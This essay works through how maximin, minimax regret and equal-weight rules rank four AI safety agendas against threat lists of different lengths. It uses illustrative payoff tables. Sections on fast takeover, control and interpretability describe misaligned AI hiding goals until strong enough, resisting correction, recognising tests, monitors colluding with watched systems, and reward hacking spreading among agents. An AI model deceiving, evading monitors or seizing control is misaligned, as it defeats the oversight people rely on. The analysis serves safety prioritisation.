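# How rankings of AI safety agendas change when the list of threats is split: a worked example

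## The decision and the three rules

A decision under ignorance is a choice made without probabilities for the things its outcome depends on. For example, a government deciding how high to build a flood wall for the year 2100 may have no odds to work from, or may have five experts who each give different odds. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well, offers several rules for such cases, which sometimes lead to different choices. AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, faces this problem because people in the field disagree about which catastrophe is coming, and work that would help a great deal against one may do almost nothing against another.

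In this example, a funder with one budget has four lines of work, or agendas, to rank. Interpretability research investigates what goes on inside an AI model. Control research designs monitoring and restrictions meant to hold even if a model is working against its developers. Governance work aims to produce laws, standards and treaties for the people who build and use AI. Cooperative AI research studies how AI systems, and the people behind them, can reach and keep agreements.

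The funder also has a list of four threats. In a fast takeover, AI systems abruptly seize power from humans. In gradual disempowerment, people hand over work and decisions to AI systems until they have little say left, without any seizure of power. Multipolar conflict is a destructive struggle among several powerful AI systems, or among the states and firms that run them. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm. These descriptions are rough, and a funder in a hurry might list only two threats, fast takeover and everything else.

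A payoff table records the funder's beliefs about the agendas, with a row for each agenda and a column for each threat (decision theorists would call the threats "states of nature"). Each cell holds a payoff, which is the number of percentage points by which a fixed extra budget for that agenda raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe if that threat is the real one. For example, a 3 in the control row and the misuse column would mean that, if misuse is the real threat, the money raises the chance by three points, say from 60 to 63 per cent. Four agendas and four threats make sixteen payoffs, and the funder's numbers for them are illustrative because nobody has measured these effects.

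The table doesn't give the probability of each threat. With agreed probabilities, the funder could multiply each payoff by the probability of its threat, add the results along each row to get that agenda's expected payoff, and fund the agenda with the highest. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, defines decisions under ignorance as those in which the agent has no subjective probabilities for some of the possible outcomes, and so cannot work out the expected value.

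Some philosophers doubt that anyone is ever in that position. Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that a minimally rational agent can always assign probabilities, and that the rules for doing without them are all terrible and useful mainly as a warning. He may well be right about a single person, but a funder is often a board, and a board whose members cannot agree on the odds still has to allocate the money. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe "deep uncertainty" as a situation with no agreement on fundamental aspects of the future. They point out that public bodies like rules without probabilities partly because a clear-cut procedure leaves less room for suspicions of favouritism. Whether the rules are terrible is a separate question, which a small example makes easier to judge.

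A village committee has to book a site for its summer fair, months ahead. It can have the field or the hall. The day will be dry or wet, and the committee has no idea which. These are the takings it expects, in pounds:

| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Field | 1,000 | 100 |
| Hall | 400 | 300 |

If one site did better in both kinds of weather, it would dominate the other, and the committee could choose it. Decision theorists agree that a choice should respect dominance, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), and the hard part is choosing when no option dominates. The committee has this problem because neither site dominates, and the funder usually has it too.

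### Maximin

Maximin ranks options by their worst payoff, highest first. Write u(a, t) for the payoff of option a in state t. The score of an option is then

minₜ u(a, t)

and the option with the largest score wins. The field's worst result is 100 and the hall's is 300, so the committee books the hall.

The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) uses losses instead of gains, so his version, called "minimax", makes the largest loss as small as possible. It is the same rule with the signs reversed. Wald thought it reasonable, in general, when no probability distribution over the states exists or the experimenter does not know it. He also noticed that the mathematics matches a game between the experimenter and Nature in which one side's gain is the other's loss. He admitted that we can hardly say Nature wants to hurt the experimenter, but since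 Nature's choice is unknown, he found it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did.

The argument for maximin is caution. A committee that books the hall will take at least £300 whatever the weather, and no other choice guarantees as much. Wald wanted satisfactory results in every state, according to *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), and maximin is deliberately ultra-conservative. That caution has an obvious appeal when the bad outcome is a catastrophe.

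Maximin's drawback is that it ignores nearly everything else in the table. If the field's dry-day takings rose from £1,000 to £1,000,000, the rule would still pick the hall. This would be sound against an opponent who could make it rain, but the weather does not depend on which site the committee has booked. The American statistician Leonard Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951, according to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), and proposed a different one that year.

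### Minimax regret

Savage's rule starts from a comparison within each column. The regret of an option in a state is the best payoff that any option has there, minus the payoff of the option in question:

r(a, t) = maxₓ u(x, t) − u(a, t)

Here x runs over all options, including a, so the best option in each column has a regret of zero. Minimax regret ranks options by their largest regret, maxₜ r(a, t), smallest first.

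On a dry day the best takings are £1,000, from the field, so the field's regret is zero and the hall's is £1,000 − £400 = £600. On a wet day the best takings are £300, from the hall, so the hall's regret is zero and the field's is £300 − £100 = £200. The largest regret is therefore £200 for the field and £600 for the hall. The committee books the field, whereas under maximin it would book the hall.

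People confuse the two rules because both compare options by a worst case. Maximin uses the worst result, while minimax regret uses the largest shortfall from the best result achievable in the state that came about. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* points out that the two rules lead to the same choice only in special cases.

Sinn (1980), in *The Principle of Insufficient Reason*, credits the regret rule to both Niehans in 1948 and Savage in 1951. Savage came to dislike the word "regret". Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, uses "loss" instead, on the grounds that "regret" is charged with emotion and suggests that the person will find out what they missed, which may never happen. A funder who backs control and sees no catastrophe, for example, will probably not learn which threat was the real one, but the regret still exists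 because it is the difference between two numbers in the table.

Minimax regret guards against a large missed opportunity. Anderson and Zachary imagine a planner with one disaster scenario in which every option does badly and the options hardly differ. Under maximin, that scenario alone determines the choice, even if a tiny improvement there means giving up substantial gains in every other scenario. Regret removes the part of the result that the planner cannot influence, so a scenario counts only to the extent that the choice makes a difference in it. Anderson and Zachary also ran a test with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin (in its form for costs) and 0.329 under minimax regret. The difference is small, and average cost is a measure that suits neither rule, since choosing the option with the lowest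 average cost across the two scenarios would do best by construction.

Savage defended the rule by imagining an argument with someone who has a tip that another option is better. The reply is that the minimax choice can lose at most a certain small amount, that anybody can check this, and that nobody can promise the same for the other option. He found this persuasive only where that largest loss is small compared with what other serious options put at risk, and he ruled out any general defence. His own counterexample is an even-money bet, offered in the early 1950s, that American cars would have given up the internal combustion engine by 1970. Anyone with ordinary knowledge of cars would have bet against this. But Savage let people mix options by tossing a coin, and under minimax regret they should then toss one to decide whether to take the bet.

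Oddly, regret also depends on which other options are available. A new option can raise the best payoff in a column, which raises the regret of every old option in that column. This can change the ranking of the old options even if nobody would choose the new one.

### The equal-weight rule

The third rule is the oldest and probably the first that most people would think of. Give each of the n states the same probability, 1/n, and rank options by their average payoff:

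(1/n) × [u(a, 1) + u(a, 2) + … + u(a, n)]

The field averages (1,000 + 100) / 2 = 550 and the hall (400 + 300) / 2 = 350. The field wins.

Gustafsson calls this the Laplace rule, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, and traces its central idea, the principle of indifference, to a memoir of 1774. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace reduces probability to counting "equally possible" cases, meaning cases we are equally undecided about. Suppose that one of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls and the other two hold only white, and that somebody draws a ball from C. We have no reason to suspect one urn more than another, so the probability that the ball is black is one third. If we then learn that A holds white balls, the probability rises to one half. It changes even though the contents of C do not, because it measures what we know.

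The same argument supports using the rule on threats. A funder who gives misuse more weight than conflict, with no reason to think it likelier, is claiming knowledge they don't have. The rule also averages every payoff in a row, whereas maximin can depend on only one. The obvious worry is that the rule treats having no reason to think one threat likelier as if it meant the threats were equally likely.

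Equal weights and minimax regret agree about the fair, as they always will with two options and two states, because both rules choose the option with the bigger lead. The field leads by £600 on a dry day, and the hall leads by £200 on a wet one, so both rules choose the field. The rules can disagree when there is a third option, so suppose the committee could also hire a marquee for the field. The marquee costs £150 and saves £200 of takings if it rains, so the fair would make £850 on a dry day and £150 on a wet one.

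| | Dry | Wet | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 200 | **550** |
| Hall | 400 | 300 | **300** | 600 | 350 |
| Field with marquee | 850 | 150 | 150 | **150** | 500 |

The best choice is now to book the hall under maximin, hire the marquee under minimax regret, and use the open field under equal weights. The results differ because each rule defines doing well in ignorance differently, not because of an arithmetic error. Mathematicians have been comparing such rules by their general properties since at least Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951).

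### Choosing the columns

Somebody has to choose the columns before any of the three rules can be applied. "Dry" and "wet" form a partition, a division of all the possibilities into states that do not overlap and leave nothing out. "Dry", "drizzle" and "downpour" form another. Both are valid, but the first ignores the difference between drizzle and downpour, so the £100 for a wet day in the field already combines the two in some proportion that the committee never wrote down.

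Savage explains this with a dozen eggs, one of them brown. For a person who cares only about the brown egg, "the brown egg is rotten" describes the world completely. For a person who cares about the whole box, it leaves open whether each of the other eleven is rotten, and so covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 different states. Savage calls the reduced description a small world. He thought using the larger world does no harm in principle, but that planning even a picnic with every contingency in view is beyond human power. A planner therefore has to choose a partition. Savage could offer no general criteria for choosing one and left it to judgement and experience, adding that in practice people agree about it fairly well. That may be true for eggs and picnics, but nobody has any experience of AI catastrophes.

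An eighteenth-century disagreement about the probability of at least one head in two throws of a coin shows how much the choice of cases can matter. Laplace counted four cases (two heads, heads then tails, tails then heads, two tails), three of them favourable, and got 3/4. His older contemporary d'Alembert stopped the game at the first head, which leaves three cases (heads at once, tails then heads, two tails). Treating these as equally possible gives 2/3. Laplace could show that 3/4 was right because the three cases are not equally probable. Heads on the first throw combines two of the four cases, so it has probability 1/2, and d'Alembert's other two cases have 1/4 each.

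He could say so because a coin has two similar faces, so it is clear which cases deserve equal weight. AI threats have no comparable natural division. Equal weights give fast takeover a probability of one half if the list has two entries and one quarter if it has four, even though nothing about AI has changed. Simply switching to a rule without probabilities doesn't help either. Anderson and Zachary warn that the minimax rules often replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. A funder who has filled in the table, picked a rule and ranked the four agendas therefore still has to check whether the ranking would stay the same with a different list of threats.

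## Drawing up the list of threats

The four threats, as roughly described, do not yet form a partition, because some catastrophes fit more than one description. Suppose two armies of AI systems fight a war, and the winning systems then refuse to hand back power. A funder could call this multipolar conflict or a fast takeover, and the payoffs in the table mean little until the funder decides which.

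Most catastrophes would have several causes in a row, so the funder has to choose which stage to classify them by. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, sort catastrophes by how they begin, but they also stress a later point, when no realistic means of recovery remain. The funder here uses that later point and assigns each case to whichever threat was at work when people lost their last realistic chance to recover, because until then the catastrophe could still be avoided. A future in which no catastrophe threatens needs no column, since there is nothing for an agenda to help avoid.

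### Fast takeover

In a fast takeover, misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, take control before people can respond. Resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal may gather resources and resist correction. It may also behave well until it is strong enough to win. Speed is therefore measured from the moment people could have noticed, so a seizure of control that takes a week after ten years of hidden preparation is still fast.

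Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could make such a takeover possible, including strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, and it is low mainly because the experiments used artificial settings. The systems studied also date from mid-2025 or earlier and are well behind today's best.

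### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose their influence without any seizure of power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems have always depended on people to function. Employers have to pay workers, who then have money to spend on what they want. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even dictators cannot ignore the population altogether. A harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much harm it can do before it dies out.

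All of this weakens if AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for human work. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that do not. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so consumers have less influence over what it produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens, as states with large oil revenues already do. Its police and army no longer contain people who might refuse an order. Ideas can spread among AI systems even if they ruin the humans who hold them.

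Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy part of society to rescue the others only moves the problem. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everybody an income, for example, people would depend on the state for money but no longer have economic influence over it. Companies can meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but decide very little. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs.

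The obvious weak point in such accounts is that people seem to let all this happen. Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that they treat technology as the driving force and leave out what people do when it threatens them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same to threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. AI will also spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China, so a uniform worldwide slide looks unlikely. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, and calls this a "social singularity".

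Some of Jedlička's critique is unfair. Jedlička holds that the gradual accounts contain only feedback that makes matters worse, but Kulveit and colleagues discuss attempts to push back and argue that these can backfire. The machine-breakers are not an encouraging precedent either, since Jedlička grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. The point about conflict is stronger, and it affects the list, because a gradual slide that provokes a war may belong under a different heading. Still, Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time. The critique gives reason to think the threat less likely, but that doesn't justify deleting its column. None of the three rules uses likelihood, so they would rank the agendas the same way whether or not Jedlička is right.

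### Multipolar conflict

Multipolar conflict includes failures to cooperate as well as open fighting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of AI systems can go wrong: miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens when systems with the same goal get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Better communication should make such failures rarer as AI improves.

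Conflict involves parties with different goals who could still gain by cooperating. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome in such a situation that could be improved for somebody without leaving anybody worse off, including war and emptying a shared lake of fish. They describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which AI models ran eight imaginary countries. All five models showed some form of escalation, even with peaceful options available. Those models are old now, but better ones don't remove the underlying difficulty, because two AI systems that do exactly what their owners want can still fight if the owners' interests clash.

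Collusion is unwanted cooperation between systems, such as pricing programs that jointly keep prices high, or an AI monitor that hides misbehavior by the system it is supposed to watch. It fits badly under multipolar conflict because the systems are cooperating. If they colluded to seize control, the funder would file that under fast takeover.

Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. A similar test for this column leaves out any catastrophe that would have happened with only one powerful party. Even with this test, the broad definition would take in much of gradual disempowerment, since firms that hand decisions to AI because their rivals do so are also failing to cooperate. The funder therefore counts a case as multipolar conflict only if the rivalry itself does the final damage, as in a war, and as gradual disempowerment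 if the rivalry only pushes everyone to give up control.

### Misuse

Misuse could mean using AI to design a biological weapon or to attack the computers that run a country's power supply. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended. The harm need not be physical, and the funder also counts illegitimately seizing control of a country as misuse.

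### Filing the hard cases

Answering four questions in order assigns any case to one threat. All four concern the moment when people lost their last realistic chance to recover.

1. Were misaligned AI systems seizing control faster than people could respond? If so, it is a fast takeover.
2. If not, did rival parties do the damage by fighting or failing to cooperate, in a way that needed more than one of them? If so, it is multipolar conflict.
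3. If not, had people deliberately set out to cause the harm? If so, it is misuse.
4. Anything left is gradual disempowerment.

Fast takeover comes first so that it means the same on both lists, and the other three entries together make up "everything else".

Suppose that, over fifteen years, people hand factories, courts and armies to AI systems, which then seize whatever remains in a single weekend. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2019 of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" and of sudden breakdowns that might follow. The case is a fast takeover if people could still have taken back control on the Friday before, but gradual disempowerment if they had lost that ability years earlier, since the weekend then changed little. People might not know that Friday which is true. An analyst who classifies disasters by their first cause would choose gradual disempowerment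 either way, and has a good argument, because fifteen years of delegation offered far more opportunities to prevent the disaster than one weekend did.

Suppose two states attack each other with AI-run weapons, and the war escalates until it has ruined most of the world. Every weapon obeyed its orders, and both governments meant to do harm. The funder files this under multipolar conflict because neither government meant to do this much harm and it took both of them to cause it. Other people would call it misuse. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the list given to a panel of experts puts autonomous weapons in the same entry as malware and bioweapons, because people deliberately use all of them as tools.

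A coup is even harder to classify. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could seize power with AI, includes a story about the head of an American government AI project who has every new system made secretly loyal to him. His combat robots eventually surround the White House. The AI does what he wants and he has no serious rival, so this is misuse. An analyst who groups threats by their remedies might put it with fast takeover, because *AI-enabled coups* says the two work in similar ways and many of the same precautions help against both. In a discussion of the report, one commenter imagined a new ruler who sincerely believes he is in charge, while AI systems that are almost certain to win in the end keep him on because he is useful. To an observer this would look exactly like a coup, but it would be a fast takeover under the first question if the AI systems had moved too quickly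 for anyone to stop them.

One case does not fit any of the threats well. Suppose the AI systems that run electricity grids across several continents fail together because of a shared fault, and society never recovers. Nobody seized power, fought or meant any harm. Under the fourth question, this counts as gradual disempowerment because people had come to depend on systems they could not replace, but that label fits poorly if the systems had been running for only a month. Sienicki and Sienicki list organisational failure as a separate threat. The funder could do the same or add a fifth column called "other", but filling in that column would mean estimating how much each agenda helps against a threat with no description.

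### How finely other people divide the risks

Published lists vary widely in length. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has four "systemic risks", including loss of control. Saeri and colleagues used 24 entries in seven groups, which they took from an earlier project that had collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks.

Their study, published in June 2026, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their minds. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the years to 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Every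 expert also picked three risks from the full list as top concerns. These were the top five on each measure, with severity estimated on the assumption that nobody adds new precautions:

| Average severity, 1 to 5 | Share of experts naming it a top concern |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, 3.49 | Weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics, 3.49 | Power centralisation, 23.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks, 3.49 | Disinformation and influence, 22.1% |
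| Power centralisation, 3.47 | Loss of consensus reality, 21.6% |
| False information, 3.44 | Dangerous capabilities, 21.6% |

The severity scores are so close that their order means little. The chances of catastrophe vary more, from 12.8 per cent for false information to 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who choose to join such a panel may be more worried than others.

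A funder could not turn these entries directly into columns. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and those chances alone add up to at least 180 per cent, whereas the probabilities in a partition cannot total more than 100 per cent. The total can be this high because several catastrophes could happen within five years and one event could count under several headings. "Dangerous capabilities", for instance, covers harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so it would fall under several of the funder's columns. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs both there and under weapons.

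They also say that their groupings may hide important distinctions. For example, the weapons entry combines national programmes for autonomous weapons with individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. They stopped at 24 because the experts already had to rate each risk in two scenarios and judge who was vulnerable and who was responsible, and a finer list would have been too much work.

Listing disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality separately could easily have affected the ranking of top concerns. The two are close enough that another researcher might have combined them. Given the same answers, between 22.1 and 43.7 per cent of experts would then have picked the combined entry, depending on how many had picked both. It would have ranked first unless more than about three quarters of the people who picked one had also picked the other.

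A smaller survey divided takeover differently, listing takeover by misaligned AI separately from AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. In February 2026, before a summit for leading people in AI safety and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), attendees said where their community should put more or less effort. The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), human takeover averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more effort on it. Misaligned takeover averaged −0.14. People who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected this later leaned towards less.

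One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and had then given them memos in favour of prioritising work on human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees' own votes had made those memos prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The critic also found the question ambiguous, since some people may have assumed a fixed total budget while others wanted more of everything. These are good reasons not to read the scores as a ranking of dangers. Another is that a vote for more effort can mean only that a subject is neglected. But the gap between the scores is large for a scale of this kind, and it would have disappeared if the survey had used a single entry for "takeover". The funder's four-threat list puts human takeover in the same column as bioterrorism, which hides a different distinction. One respondent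 wanted less effort on bioterrorism than on authoritarian takeover, because national security agencies were likely to deal with bioterrorism anyway.

### Why use two threats, or four

The best reason to list only two threats, fast takeover and everything else, is that a fast takeover allows no second chance. The survivors of a terrible war or a biological attack might be able to change the rules and try again, but nobody could do so after a fast takeover. Uuk and colleagues concentrate on AI systems that seek power because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that behaves unpredictably. A funder who worries most about mistakes that people cannot learn from has good reason to give fast takeover its own column. The two-threat list has no gaps, because "everything else" includes whatever the funder failed to think of. It also needs eight payoffs instead of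 sixteen.

Gradual disempowerment complicates this argument. Kulveit and colleagues think it could become effectively irreversible, in which case it also allows no second chance. But it leaves people years to respond, if they recognise what is happening.

The main reason to list four threats is that they have different remedies. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that routes to catastrophe need not share causes or safeguards. Making an AI system faithfully follow its designers' intentions removes the cause of a fast takeover, but the system could still be used in a war or help make human workers unnecessary. A single payoff for "everything else" has to combine three threats in some unstated proportion, like the village committee's £100 for a wet day. Four columns show these differences, but the misuse column still combines a coup with a man-made pandemic, and a funder could split it for the same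 reason.

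## Estimating what each agenda does against each threat

Once the threats are defined, the funder can fill in the payoff table. Each payoff assumes that the other three agendas continue as they are.

| | Fast takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Multipolar conflict | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 30 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Governance | 12 | 30 | 4 | 32 |
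| Cooperative AI | 9 | 10 | 48 | 2 |

The numbers are illustrative. The evidence supports at most their rough order within each threat's column, for example that control does more than governance against a fast takeover. Comparisons between columns are even harder to support. Nobody could show that cooperative AI should score higher against conflict (48) than control does against a fast takeover (40), because the two agendas have no common test.

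The payoffs are also very large. If cooperative AI can add 48 points in the conflict column, the chance of avoiding catastrophe there must be 52 per cent or less without the money. A real grant would probably achieve a small fraction of this. Dividing all sixteen payoffs by ten would leave every ranking the same, though, because all three rules only compare payoffs with one another. The funder still needs a reason for each high or low number, because the rankings depend on that pattern.

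### Asking the experts

The funder could start by asking people who do the research. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues did this in *Expert Survey* (2025) for 105 areas of technical work on AI safety and security. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each expert rated only areas they knew about, so each area received about five assessments on average.

The experts rated their agreement with two statements about an area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied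 the two average ratings to get a score out of 25.

Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow came first, with 21.25. Next came tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22), and tests for deception, scheming and related abilities (20.19). These are the areas in the top 15 that come closest to the funder's agendas:

| Research area | Place | Importance | Tractability | Score |
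|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Measuring and testing groups of AI systems | 7 | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| Security of groups of AI systems | 8 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
| Safety when AI systems interact | 11 | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| Control of untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |

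The differences are small, and few people rated each area. The top place depends on three ratings for importance and four for tractability, so one more respondent could have changed it. The ranking also depends on how the areas are divided. Control comes 15th under its own name, but the funder would also count much of the monitoring work in fourth place as control. Governance is missing because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately covered only technical research.

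Even a much bigger survey of the same kind could not fill in the funder's table, because the experts rated importance and tractability overall, not for each threat. An area that almost eliminated one threat and did nothing about the other three could get the same score as an area that helped a little against all four. The threshold of 100 deaths is also far below the scale of the catastrophes on the funder's list. The survey is a good reason to take these research areas seriously, but the funder has to estimate the payoffs by working out how each agenda would reduce each risk.

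### Control

Control research tries to limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. Developers monitor what the model does, restrict what it can access and step in if something looks wrong.

Control is the most direct answer to a fast takeover, and its payoff of 40 is the highest in that column. Monitoring reveals an attempt earlier, which gives people more time to respond, and restrictions make the attempt harder to complete.

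The agenda has also moved beyond theory. O'Brien and colleagues trace it to Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory that first applied it to models that only answer questions. Researchers have since extended it to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Google DeepMind and staff at the UK AI Security Institute have endorsed the approach. Nearly all leading developers now monitor their models in some way, though some much more carefully than others, so the funder's money would improve a practice already in use.

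There are two good reasons to doubt the 40. Leading models can often detect when they are being tested, so safeguards that work in a test may not work as well in real use. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and nobody can reliably check whether the monitoring systems are trustworthy. If models improve faster than the methods for overseeing them, control might fail in the case it is meant for.

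Control gets only 3 against gradual disempowerment. Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with an AI system that does exactly what the bank wants. A monitor would have no misbehavior to report, even if every bank, court and ministry did the same. Control gets the 3 because monitoring produces records that might at least show people how much they have handed over.

Control could stop a military system from escalating against its orders, but not two obedient systems from fighting a war their owners had ordered. Its payoff against multipolar conflict is therefore 6.

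The 15 for misuse is higher because a developer who monitors a model also sees what its users are doing. Anthropic, for example, reported detecting and blocking an attempt in September 2025 to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models. But this works only while the developer is running the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a monitor. In mid-2026 the best open-weight models were roughly 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, depending on the ability. Control would not help much against a coup by the head of an AI project either, since that person may decide what the monitors look for.

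### Interpretability

An AI model consists of billions of numbers set by training, not by a programmer, so its developers can't read the code to find out why it did something. Interpretability researchers look for patterns inside the model that correspond to an idea, a fact or an intention to deceive. They then test whether changing a pattern changes what the model does.

The main argument for this work is that a misaligned model waiting for a chance to act on its goals would behave just like a safe one, especially if it can recognise a test. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, it could not treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment because the model's written reasoning so often mentioned that it might be in a test. A dependable method for examining a model's internals could reveal a hidden goal, and the developer could then retrain the model or decide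 not to use it.

Interpretability gets 30 against a fast takeover, ten less than control, because finding a hidden goal doesn't stop the model from pursuing it unless someone acts on the finding. The methods are also less mature. Some leading developers use them to supplement alignment tests and monitor deployed models, but it isn't clear how often they outperform simpler methods. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, research on how language models reason got a perfect 5.00 for importance but only 3.50 for tractability. Few people rated it, but the gap matters to a funder because the payoff depends on both how useful a complete solution would be and how much a fixed budget can achieve.

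An experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows what these methods can add and how uncertain their results can be. Vaid studied AI agents that cheat on programming tests after seeing a teammate do so. To test whether a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, treated a teammate's success as permission, Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. On its scale, 0 stood for an agent working alone and 1 for an agent with explicit permission to cheat. Agents scored 0.49 (margin of error 0.36 to 0.61) when the team's records showed that the cheat had been accepted, and 0.35 (0.22 to 0.47) when they showed the same cheat without a verdict. This suggests that the model treats acceptance partly as permission, which its behaviour alone could not show. But the margins of error overlap, and a small model is much easier to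 study than the ones that might attempt a takeover.

The other three payoffs are modest. Against gradual disempowerment, interpretability gets 10 because people keep more real authority over a decision if they can check the reasons for it. A judge who can see why an AI adviser recommends a sentence can more easily overrule it. But interpretability doesn't reduce the commercial pressure to drop the judge.

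The 8 for multipolar conflict is based on the assumption that rivals sometimes let each other inspect their systems, which could reduce fears of a surprise attack. They will rarely want to, since an inspection could reveal secrets.

Misuse gets 12. Developers could watch for internal signs that a model is helping someone build a weapon, even if the request looks innocent. As with control, this does not work on a model that the attacker has downloaded. Auditors could also search a model for a secret loyalty to one person.

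### Governance

Governance usually includes treaties, but this row covers only national rules for AI developers, outside audits, and mandatory incident reporting. A funder who also counted treaties would have to give governance a higher payoff against conflict, which could change the rankings.

Governance has its highest payoff, 32, against misuse. A rule can require developers to test whether a model helps people make pathogens, add safeguards before release and let an outside auditor check both. If somebody gets past one company's safeguards, compulsory reporting warns the others. Rules are especially useful where developers have good methods but don't use them. For example, the technical methods for preventing sexual deepfakes are fairly mature, and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt them. National rules do not reach a foreign developer who publishes an open-weight model,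 which leaves a large gap in this protection. A government planning its own coup is also unlikely to enforce the rules against itself.

The estimate of 30 for gradual disempowerment depends on how a rule can change competition. A shop that closes on Sundays loses customers to one that stays open, unless the law closes every shop. Similarly, a country could require developers to sell banks only systems that a person can overrule, so that no bank would lose business to a domestic rival by keeping people in charge. Incident reports and audits would also show the public how quickly AI was replacing human decisions.

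There is less evidence for this benefit than for the one against misuse. Research on how institutions should adapt to an economy full of AI agents is still early, and existing institutions may adapt too slowly. Foreign competitors could still undercut the country's banks. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies can use their growing wealth to influence the law, which applies here too because the companies these rules restrain would have good reason to weaken them.

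Governance gets 12 against a fast takeover. An audit could catch a dangerous model, but auditors have to rely on tests that the model may recognise. Companies also use their strongest models internally before release, often where outsiders can't see. Incident reports may help prevent later accidents, but they are of little use after a successful takeover.

The lowest payoff in the row is 4, for multipolar conflict. A British rule binds a developer in London but not a rival government's weapons laboratory. National rules might stop a careless company from selling agents that escalate disputes, but they can't prevent conflict between two hostile states.

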